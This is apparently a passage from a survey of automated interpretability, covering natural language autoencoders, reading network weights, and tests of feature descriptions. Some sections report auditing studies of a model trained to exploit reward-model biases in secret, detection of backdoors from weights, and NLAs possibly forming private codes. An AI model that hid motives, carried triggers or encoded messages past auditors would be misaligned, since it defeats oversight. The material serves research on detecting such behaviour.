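Anthropic's last test used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had been trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, including a supposed Oxford study, and had then learned to exploit those biases in secret. An automated auditor with an NLA could identify this motive without access to the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help the auditor do so.

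This result is useful for auditors, but the statements about reward models might not have come from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained traces of the invented documents. There is some evidence that the activations mattered too, since NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### False details that cost nothing

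NLAs often confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to check what NLA explanations of Opus 4.6's activations claimed about the input text. About 64% of claims about the text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. For a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

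The researchers advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because true claims recur more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the details of an explanation matter little to reconstruction. Dingeto took explanations from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and reconstructed the activation from the edited text. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes made a noticeable difference, though the true share is probably higher because the test also missed many claims that should have mattered. Paraphrasing an explanation did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the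 reconstruction, so the score depends on the general meaning. Simple probes also had trouble finding the details in the activations, which suggests that many of them weren't there.

A verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries real information. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs on artificial texts whose content he knew exactly, and a separately trained reconstructor couldn't use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in Claude's NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so private codes don't seem to explain the false claims in those explanations.

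The warm start strongly affects how much of an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a test in which one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B began from Claude's usual guesses and another from guesses that Claude had made false on purpose. The two ended with nearly equal FVEs, 0.70 and 0.68, but 7.6% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's figure had been 21% before reinforcement learning, so optimising reconstruction made its claims less accurate. Training did remove material that carried no information. When Claude ended every guess with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The target model and the training set were both small, and Opus 4.6's NLA is much more accurate, though its FVE is no higher.

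Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation accurately. Denamganaï's experiments support this. A language model acting as judge read an explanation and had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of accounts. The explanation helped a great deal when the false accounts described other conversations, but little when they differed from the true one in only one or two claims. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled explanations and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% with explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answer and 92% to 100% with the transcript itself.

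A user who has the transcript doesn't need an NLA for such questions, so Denamganaï also tested whether the methods could reveal something the transcript can't, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Denamganaï established this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activations of both target models, but the NLAs' explanations never mentioned the hint, and the oracle's answers revealed little more.

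## Reading components from their weights

Nearly every explanation so far depends on inputs that someone chose, either as example texts or as SAE training data. Weights don't have this limit, because they determine what the target model does on every possible input.

The difference between reading weights and reading activations matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. An auditor who never tries the trigger records only ordinary activations, but the backdoor is still in the weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites work showing that some backdoors have triggers that no efficient search could find, so testing a model's behaviour can't rule them out.

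### Size, labels and reordered neurons

The weights of a large model don't fit into another model's input. *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B, whose context window holds 131,072 tokens. Even if each token's vector carried 4,096 weights, the window would hold only 6.7% of the model's 8 billion weights. An attention head with 2.1 million weights would fit in 512 such tokens.

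Labels are scarce too. Researchers can train networks to have a known property, but Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that an auxiliary model trained on these networks is useful only if it generalises to other properties, since researchers already know about the properties they trained in.

Many different sets of weights also produce exactly the same behaviour. A feed-forward block adds up the contributions of its neurons:

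$$\sum_i g(x \cdot w_i)\, v_i$$

where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$. Let one neuron have input weights (1, 0) and output weight 3, and another have input weights (0, 1) and output weight 5. On the input (2, 4), with the ReLU as $g$, they contribute 2 × 3 and 4 × 5, for a total of 26. Listing the second neuron first changes both weight matrices but not the total. Sixteen neurons have about 21 trillion possible orders, and each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. With the ReLU, one can also double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights without any effect.

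An auxiliary model has to treat all these versions as the same network. Atkinson describes three ways to achieve this. Graph networks treat each neuron as a point and each weight as a connection, so the neurons have no order. However, these networks are slow and need a lot of memory. Other designs build the symmetry into the auxiliary model's layers, which is more efficient but takes careful work for each new target architecture. The simplest way is to add reordered copies of each network to the training data.

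### Recovering programs from compiled networks

One way to get correct labels is to write the explanation first and build the network from it. *Tracr*, a compiler from DeepMind, converts a program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

In 2023, Langosco and colleagues trained an auxiliary model on such pairs to recover the program from the weights. According to Atkinson, they also trained auxiliary models to detect backdoors in image models. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used compiled pairs in the same way, as a first step towards fully automated interpretability. Such decompilers can do well on compiled networks. In one project, 73% of the recovered programs did the same thing as the originals, sometimes with different code.

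However, compiled networks are unusually easy to read. Most of their weights are zero and each part does one job, whereas ordinary training leaves nearly all the weights in use and produces superposition. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small, ordinarily trained transformers as equivalent RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough for the task. This often gave a simple, readable program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those it had trained on. The method doesn't train an auxiliary model, but its results could provide more realistic examples for training one.

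### Recognising what an image classifier detects

Atkinson tested whether an auxiliary model can predict from a classifier's weights which class the classifier recognises. The targets were 60,000 image classifiers, each trained to distinguish one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the other 999. All started from the same pretrained network with 1.2 million weights, and Atkinson reset and retrained only the last 400,000. The auxiliary model, a transformer with 400 million parameters, received each of the seven retrained matrices as one vector and predicted the class.

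At first, the model's ten best guesses included the correct class 47% of the time. Atkinson then added up to 400 copies of each classifier, with the neurons reordered, to the training data. This raised the figure to 86.2%, and the single best guess was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The order of the neurons had apparently caused most of the difficulty.

This task was easier than reading unrelated networks because the classifiers shared their early layers. Their retrained weights all act on the same image features, so similar weights mean similar things in every classifier. The explainers that Li and colleagues trained on directions had the same advantage when explainer and target used the same coordinates.

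Atkinson also trained a few classifiers to recognise two classes instead of one. The auxiliary model's top two guesses included at least one of the classes in 28.8% of cases, but both in only 1.4%. In another test, Atkinson shuffled the neurons in some layers without moving the weights attached to them. This destroys the classifier's behaviour but keeps simple statistics of each layer, such as the average size of its weights. If the auxiliary model relied only on how the weights fit together, it should then do no better than chance. With one layer shuffled it still did far better than chance, and its accuracy fell further with each additional layer. It therefore relied partly on the statistics and partly on how the weights fit together.

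Such training also needs many target models. In a small experiment on text, Atkinson trained 5,000-parameter networks to accept either any run of the letter "a" or only runs of even length. The auxiliary model needed more than 100,000 of these networks to reliably tell the two kinds apart.

### Weight rows as tokens

Kabra and colleagues used a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, as the auxiliary model so that a user could ask it questions about a network in words. The target networks are whole but tiny transformers, with one layer, two attention heads, 16 neurons and a residual stream of 8 dimensions. Each reads four tokens and assigns them to one of ten classes. The researchers count about 2,000 weights in each target, about a thousandth as many as in the single attention head mentioned above. This count excludes the embedding table, which the auxiliary model doesn't receive.

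The researchers cut each weight matrix into rows and turn each row $w$ into one token vector:

$$t = Pw + \tau$$

The learned matrix $P$ maps the row's 8 or 16 numbers to the 2,048 that Qwen's residual stream requires. The learned vector $\tau$ marks which matrix the row came from. The input weights of the 16 neurons, for example, become 16 tokens with the same $\tau$. The question follows these tokens as ordinary text. Every training step uses different targets, so the oracle can't memorise them.

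Before training the oracle to answer questions, Kabra and colleagues tested whether it could learn to calculate with weights. They gave it a random ten-row matrix and a vector, and asked which row had the largest dot product with the vector. Accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%, for some 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without $\tau$, the oracle never learned the task because it couldn't distinguish the matrix's tokens from the vector's.

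They next asked the oracle for the result of a whole feed-forward block, $h + g(hW_{in})W_{out}$, in a single pass. Accuracy stalled at 45% because the oracle had learned to answer from the first term, $h$, and made no real use of the matrices. A classifier that used only $h$ was right 45.1% of the time. To see how this shortcut can work, suppose the correct answer is the position of the larger of two entries in the sum, and $h$ is (3, 1). If the block adds (0.5, 1), the sum is (3.5, 2), and looking only at $h$ still gives the right answer. If it adds (−1, 2), the sum is (2, 3), and the shortcut fails.

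The solution was to split the computation between the oracle and ordinary code. To simulate one run of the target, the oracle makes five passes, each multiplying a vector by one weight matrix. The code does the rest, including the nonlinearity, the normalisation and the addition of $h$. This simulation was right on 99% of tests with new networks.

That figure is weak evidence of understanding. Multiplying a matrix by a vector is trivial, as Kabra and colleagues acknowledge, and code handled all the steps that combine the products into a working network. The researchers wanted to test whether a language model can learn to use weights supplied as vectors. The model learned to do this, but it couldn't learn to chain several such steps in one pass, which is what working out a network's behaviour requires.

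### Detecting backdoors without training on them

For auditing, Kabra and colleagues trained an oracle to answer 17 set questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", with short answers from a fixed vocabulary. They trained it on about 4,400 small networks, most of which they had given a harmless defect. In some they set neurons to zero or added noise to the weights. Others had learned to favour one class whenever a certain token appeared, which is the defect most like a backdoor. None of the training networks had a real backdoor.

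The test set had 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. The oracle answered 13 questions about each, and the researchers combined its preferences for suspicious answers into one score per network. An AUROC of 0.93 means that the network with the backdoor gets the higher score in about 2,325 of the 2,500 possible pairs of one clean network and one with a backdoor.

The oracle scored 0.93 on the simplest kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture that included harder kinds, whose traces in the weights were fainter, in different places or disguised. At the threshold the researchers chose for the simplest kind, the oracle caught 94% of the backdoors but also flagged 20% of the clean networks, which they consider too many for practical use.

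A formula based on statistics of the attention weights did slightly better than the oracle on the simplest backdoors in the mixed test, scoring 0.93 against 0.89. But on one of the harder kinds the formula scored 0.45, below chance, while the oracle scored at least 0.74 on every kind. This consistency is the best argument for a trained reader, because an auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of backdoor to expect.

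The oracle seems to detect unusual weights without identifying what they do. Its AUROC on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when its training started from the version that had learned to simulate networks. The simulation training helped with the simplest backdoors, but the oracle then performed at chance on one of the harder kinds. Kabra and colleagues conclude that it detects "statistical correlates" of backdoors. They didn't compare it with a small classifier trained on the same networks, so the language model may not be necessary.

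### General models given weights as text

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra without training it specially for the task. They printed the weights of small networks as text and asked Astra what each network did. Without any tools, Astra named the game that each of four networks played and the shape that each of three image generators drew. The researchers concluded that such models can read weights "natively", and far better than people could be expected to.

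In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) replied that the game networks were easy to identify. Each input stood for one kind of object on one square of a grid, and the prompt labelled the kinds, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of Python turn the first layer into maps showing where on the grid each kind of object matters. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, the paddle's row stands out at the bottom.

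Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed the result and found its limits. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 runs. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the values within each matrix, so the answers came from the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered the layout of all three but missed most of the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. An earlier network had learned to use only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it never identified that the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing.

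Networks written by a language model are much easier to read. Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Given these weights and the rules of the game, Astra and Claude each translated the network into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. This network is close to a compiled program, so the result supports the doubt about Tracr that success on compiled weights is weak evidence of success on trained ones.

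### Working out a head's role from its matrices

Printing weights as text is practical only for small networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights*, which repeats the Astra study with Claude Opus 5.5, reports that even a compact format takes 2.6 tokens per weight. At that rate, the 7.1 million weights of the small language models in one of its experiments would need about 19 million tokens. Claude therefore worked with the weights in a Python session, where it could do calculations on them but could not run the model.

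Such calculations can reveal part of what an attention head does. A head that attends to a position with residual stream $x$ copies $x W_V W_O$ from it, so the product $M = W_V W_O$ describes everything the head can do to the information it moves. Suppose that (1, 0) stands for "Ada" and (0, 1) for "Quill", and that

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attending to "Ada" then adds (2, 0) to the stream, which is more of "Ada", so the head copies.

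The experiment left out the embedding table, so Claude didn't have the vectors for individual tokens. But it could still compute the eigenvalues of $M$, the factors by which $M$ stretches the directions it doesn't turn. Here both eigenvalues are 2, and large positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying. Eigenvalues also avoid the problem of equivalent weights. Reordering a head's internal dimensions changes $W_V$ and $W_O$ but not their product, and the eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream.

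An induction head also relies on an earlier head that copies each token forward one position. If $M_p$ is the earlier head's product, position $j$ contains $x_{j-1}M_p$. Leaving out everything else in the stream, the induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, before scaling, is

$$(x_i W_Q)(x_{j-1} M_p W_K)^\top = x_i\,\big(W_Q W_K^\top M_p^\top\big)\,x_{j-1}^\top$$

If the matrix in brackets multiplies every vector by 5, the score is 5 when the current token matches the one before position $j$, and 0 otherwise. In "Ada Quill met Ada", the second "Ada" therefore attends to "Quill". Elhage and colleagues developed this analysis in 2021, and Claude used it in all 15 runs although the prompt didn't suggest it.

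Each of the three target models had 24 heads and had learned to predict Python code, romanised Japanese or English one character at a time. To find the correct answers, the study ran the complete models on random characters repeated twice and measured where each head attended. Each model had one strong copying head, and Claude's list included it in all 15 runs. The list contained only that head for the Japanese model, but usually included two or three weakly copying heads as well for the other two. Luck can't explain this result, since four heads picked at random would include the right one only a sixth of the time.

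Claude missed the Python model's strongest head for copying tokens forward. It had assumed such heads are always in the first layer, but this one was in the third.

Code does the exact calculations, as in the method that worked for Kabra and colleagues, but Claude decides which products to compute, using published knowledge of how transformers work. Claude can therefore study far larger networks than the trained oracle can, though it may look only for mechanisms that researchers have already described.

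### Reading or guessing

When asked what language each model had learned, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so its correct answer for the English model doesn't show that it could identify the language from the weights. The weights did contain a clue that the Python model was different, since it used a much larger set of characters than the others. Claude measured this but still answered "English". In the original study, Astra named the right language for all three of its models, in two attempts each.

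Other experiments in the study also turned up default answers:

| What Claude had to name | Networks tested | Default answer | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training language | Python, Japanese, English | English | 15 of 15 |
| Control task, networks with 8 inputs and 4 outputs | four tasks | LunarLander | 26 of 28 |
| Control task, networks with 10 inputs and 5 outputs | the same four | another benchmark of that shape | 21 of 28 |
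| Images drawn | circles, squares, triangles | handwritten digits | 11 of 21 |

In the control tasks, a network steers something simple, such as a cart or a spacecraft. The study added unused inputs and outputs so that all the networks had the same shape and it wouldn't reveal the task. The first version mistakenly used the exact shape of LunarLander, a standard spacecraft task, and Claude nearly always named that task. In the second version, Claude was right in all seven runs in which it noticed that some inputs might be unused, and wrong in the other 21.

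Claude made some use of the weights, since it correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained. It also named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 runs. The Atari networks take the game console's memory as input, and Claude found the memory locations with the largest weights. It then recognised Pong and Breakout largely because it remembered published lists of what those locations store. Reordering the hidden neurons made little difference, with six of eight answers correct, but this is a weak control here because reordering doesn't change the total size of the weights from each input.

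A better control changes the meaning of the outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude a classifier for CIFAR-10, a well-known set of images of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Ahmed had rearranged the outputs, moving the vehicles to positions that normally belong to animals. Claude correctly grouped these four outputs but named them according to the standard order, mistaking automobile and truck for deer and horse. All nine of its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong. In another run, it mistook a classifier of satellite images for one of animals and called the output for trees "frog". Claude found real structure in the weights but took the names from memory, a difference that correct answers would have hidden. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once.

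### From a suspicious network to its behaviour

Editing a model can test a claim about one of its components, but a successful edit doesn't show that the claim has identified the one component responsible for a behaviour. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra, which could analyse the model's weights and run it on a limited number of practice problems, traced the repetition to a direction that two layers write to the residual stream. Removing that direction raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the replication, Claude raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% without changing those layers, by rescaling the final layer's output and changing the output scores of two tokens, one of them "Wait".

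Claude also had to decide which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M would agree with a user's wrong suggestions. Astra had failed in all four attempts from weights alone. Claude was right in all six attempts, but these covered only three pairs of models, each seen twice. It also had the embedding table, which let it calculate which heads copy answer labels such as "A" and "B".

The study then checked whether the heads Claude named attended much more to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model. In all six runs where Claude saw only the weights, the head it named failed this check. In six further runs, Claude could also see attention patterns, and every head it named passed. The check was partly unfair to the first group, because those answers were about what the heads copy, while the check measured where they attend. The copying claims remain unconfirmed because the study didn't test them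 by removing the heads.

Goworek and colleagues tried a similar audit for backdoors. They trained small language models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, then gave Astra one such model and a clean one as text files, with no way to run code. Astra picked the altered model in 10 of 10 runs when the backdoor had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from a little extra training at the end. The ten runs in each case used the same pair of models, so the results show how consistent Astra's choice was, but not how often it would be right about other pairs.

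In the first case, Astra found that training had clearly changed the vectors of several rare tokens in one model but not in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. It did worse on adapters, small sets of weights added to a model to change its behaviour. Given two adapters, it identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 runs when that adapter always affected the model, but did no better than chance when that adapter contained a backdoor. Astra never identified a trigger or described what the altered model would do in any of these audits.

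## Tests of whether a description is true

Researchers test a description of a component by using it to predict something they can measure, because nobody can look up what the component is for. A false description passes if the test leaves out the cases where it fails. For example, simulation scores depend mostly on a neuron's strongest activations, and Huang and colleagues found that explanations with high scores were often wrong about other text. Later tests check for this mistake and several others.

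### Right about the strongest examples, wrong about the rest

A description can be used to classify texts by whether they activate a feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built two scores on this idea, both using a language model as the grader. In detection, the grader reads the description and a passage, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the grader predicts whether they activate the feature. A description that gives the right word but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

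Computing either score cost less than a fifth as much as simulation with the same grader, so the researchers could test each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. They spread the activating passages evenly over ten levels of activation. Descriptions written from only the strongest examples worked well for ruling out inactive passages, but their accuracy fell sharply on weaker activations. Accuracy fell less for descriptions written from examples of all strengths, although some of these were too broad to be useful.

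The choice of inactive passages also matters. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". For this feature, the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. In the invented counts below, 60 of 100,000 passages contain "don't stop", 40 contain "won't stop" and 900 contain "stop" in another context.

| Passages tested | Description | Active, covered | Active, missed | Inactive, covered | Inactive, not covered | Recall | Precision |
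|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | "stop" | 100 | 0 | 900 | 99,000 | 100% | 10% |
| All 100,000 | "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 40 | 0 | 99,900 | 60% | 100% |
| 100 active, 100 random inactive | "stop" | 100 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 100% | 99% |
| 100 active, 100 random inactive | "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60% | 100% |
| 100 active, 100 inactive with "stop" | "stop" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
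| 100 active, 100 inactive with "stop" | "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60% | 100% |

Nine out of ten passages that fit the broad description don't activate the feature. The random test includes only one such passage, because fewer than one inactive passage in a hundred contains "stop". The broad description is therefore right on 199 of the test's 200 passages, and the narrow one on 160. When every inactive passage contains "stop", the broad description is right on only 100, no better than guessing, while the narrow one is still right on 160.

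In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) make the test harder by searching for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They found that existing methods tend to produce descriptions that are too broad. They got better results by writing each description as a set of separate components and revising it step by step.

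Counterexamples can also disprove more ambitious claims, such as that a feature detects reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to do so. They tested whether inserting individual tokens into other text was enough to activate the features, and had a language model write counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a shopping list activates a feature, for instance, the feature probably detects the word rather than reasoning. None of the features passed their tests for genuine reasoning features.

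Features can also respond to fewer texts than their activating examples suggest. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many features that look interpretable fail to activate on new texts similar to those examples. A description of such a feature can fit every known example and still have poor precision.

### What a component responds to and what it causes

One feature activates on text about competition in business and finance, but strengthening it makes the target model write about war. Only the two facts together suggest the feature's role, which is to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al. (2025) use this example in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* to argue that a description should pass both an "input-based" and an "output-based" test. He et al. later used both tests to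 evaluate SAEExplainer.

For the input score, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The target model processes all ten. The description passes if the feature's peak activation is higher, on average, in the first five than in the other five.

To compute the output score, the researchers hold the feature at a high value while the target model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeat this with two randomly chosen features. A judge model then reads the description and all three sets of texts, and must pick the set generated with the described feature.

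Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence that an explainer can work from:

- **MaxAct** uses the texts that activate the feature most.
- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the target model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer sees the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
- **TokenChange** strengthens the feature while the model reads random texts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

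MaxAct usually did best on the input test and worst on the output test, often by a wide margin. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of its descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74.0% for TokenChange. Transluce selected its descriptions by simulation score, which measures how well they predict activations. Of these, 89.8% passed the input test, but they also did worse on the output test than descriptions based on output tokens. Selecting descriptions this way therefore doesn't ensure that they describe a neuron's effects well.

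An explainer given all three kinds of evidence generally did better on both tests than one given a single kind. But the best output scores were only about 66% for features of the residual stream and 45% to 50% for features of feed-forward blocks, compared with 33% for chance.

The input test is lenient. The description "the word 'stop'" would pass if just one of the five sentences contained "don't stop", because the average would be above zero. A high input score is therefore weak evidence that a description is precise.

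Methods that don't need example texts can also describe features that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts based on the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange listed for them. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from feed-forward blocks.

Paulo and colleagues used a different measure of effects, the intervention score. It measures how much more predictable a description becomes to a language model after that model reads text written with the feature strengthened. Across features, this score for descriptions of effects correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing score for descriptions of triggers. A feature that looks uninterpretable from its example texts may therefore have a clear effect. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words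 related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

### One description for many components

A description can be correct about a component without distinguishing it from others. The human labels that McCann examined covered 722 features, but only 235 of the labels were different, and "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. Picking out one feature from 722 takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.5 bits of information, and the average label supplies 6.65 bits. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features, since $2^{2.85}$ is 7.2.

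Also knowing the feature's layer narrows the candidates, because more than half of the reused labels occur in more than one layer. But the 101 features labeled "plural nouns" come from only 18 layers, an average of more than five per layer.

Detection can't reveal this problem because it tests a description on one feature at a time. If two features have the same description and activate on the same test passages, they must get the same score. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which compares a feature $f$ with $k$ other features that tend to activate on the same texts:

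$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+, E_f) > J(t^-, E_f)\big)$$

Here $E_f$ is the description of $f$, and $g$ is another feature. The text $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. $J$ is a judge model's estimate of how likely a text is to activate a feature with a given description. Suppose $f$ responds to plurals in algebra and $g$ to plurals in other scientific text. The description "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so it scores about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

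With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this would take about 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann hasn't yet tried it or measured how often labels written by language models collide.

McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. This seems too crude, because it would reduce a perfect score for "plural nouns" to 0.01 even if some of the 101 features with that description do the same thing. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing a word.

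Some features have similar effects even though they activate on different tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features of Pythia-160M, one that activates on "the" and another that activates on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their directions are similar, however, and adding either one to the residual stream raised the model's score for the token "aim" by about the same amount. A description of these features' effects might not distinguish them, although a description of what activates them would.

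### One component with several meanings

Zhang and Wang also imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A description that leaves out Los Angeles would nearly always pass a test on 100 random tokens, because 99% of such samples contain neither name.

Each question in the DAME test gives a language model a description of a feature and three texts, one that activates the feature strongly, one moderately and one weakly. The model has to rank the texts by how strongly they activate it. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six.

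Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 synthetic features by pairing each correct description with a false one that swapped strong and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Scores based on predicting activation levels, as a simulator does, did so for 67, and scores based on a yes-or-no judgement did so for at most 22. Yes-or-no scores were bound to do poorly on this test because the swap doesn't change whether the feature is active.

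They then applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs, grouping each SAE's features by their average share of its total activation. The quarter with the largest share scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it, but it appeared in about two-thirds of the SAEs. Users are most likely to rely on the features with the largest share, since these account for most of an SAE's activation on an input.

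A feature with only one meaning can still get a low ranking score, because its activation strengths can be hard to rank. Zhang and Wang therefore trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, so that they could test the features without relying on a language model's judgement. The features with the largest share of activation were again less likely to stay within a single concept.

A component with several meanings can be given several descriptions. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one broad description of a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly, then split that description into simple conditions. They group similar conditions and revise a description for each group using feedback from the neuron's activations. This gave an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to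 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

The revisions raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10. In Llama's layer 5, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. But both versions used several descriptions, so the comparison shows the benefit of revising them, not of having more than one. The method also optimises each description for its own group of texts. Even if each description does well on its group, the set could still miss a meaning or cover many texts that don't activate the neuron.

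### Tests with a known answer

These tests would be easier to trust if researchers knew the correct description in advance. *FIND* (2023) provides functions whose correct descriptions are known. They are built to resemble components of a network, and include mathematical functions, operations on strings and synthetic neurons. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes a synthetic neuron that responds to ground transportation. An agent built on a language model can try any input, such as "tree" or "car", to narrow down what the neuron responds to. A separate model, trained for the purpose, compares the agent's description with the correct one.

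Gordon gives the example answer "selective for road transportation, and not air or sea travel". This description is close to the correct one but wrong about trains, and only someone who already knew the correct one would be sure to notice.

The agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They often got the general behaviour right but missed details where the function was noisy or irregular, mostly because they hadn't tried enough inputs there. Giving them relevant examples at the start helped considerably. The failure rate was measured on language models from 2023 and doesn't show how current ones would do.

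A stricter test is whether someone can rebuild a network from its description. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of small transformers without training them. Claude wrote networks for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and four language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. It then described its best network for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt the network from only the description and the task. The rebuilt networks scored 100% on every algorithmic task and lost an average of 1.4 points on the language tasks.

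These results alone reveal little about the descriptions, because Claude had already reached 100% on every algorithmic task when it wrote the originals and might have managed without a description. Mehta and colleagues therefore also had Claude rebuild the networks without descriptions. The algorithmic networks rebuilt this way had on average 2,043 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 1.74 times for those rebuilt from descriptions. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks' predictions correlated with the originals' at 0.74 with a description and 0.51 without. This suggests that the descriptions did convey how the originals worked, though not completely.

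The originals were also unusually easy to describe, because the instructions asked Claude to make them understandable. For the algorithmic tasks, the smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. One of them finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$. Starting from (12, 8), it gets (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and finally (4, 0), so the answer is 4. One sentence describes nearly everything this network does, but a trained network may have no such short description.

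Researchers could still run this test on a component of a trained network by building a replacement from the component's description and putting it into the network, much as Hayes and colleagues did with attention patterns. A vague description would be at a disadvantage because the replacement must produce a specific activation on every input.

### Language models as graders

In most of these tests, a language model applies the description to new texts or writes texts that fit it. As with simulation, a low score may be due to the description, the grader or the component itself. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes avoiding this problem by measuring how interpretable a feature is without writing a description.

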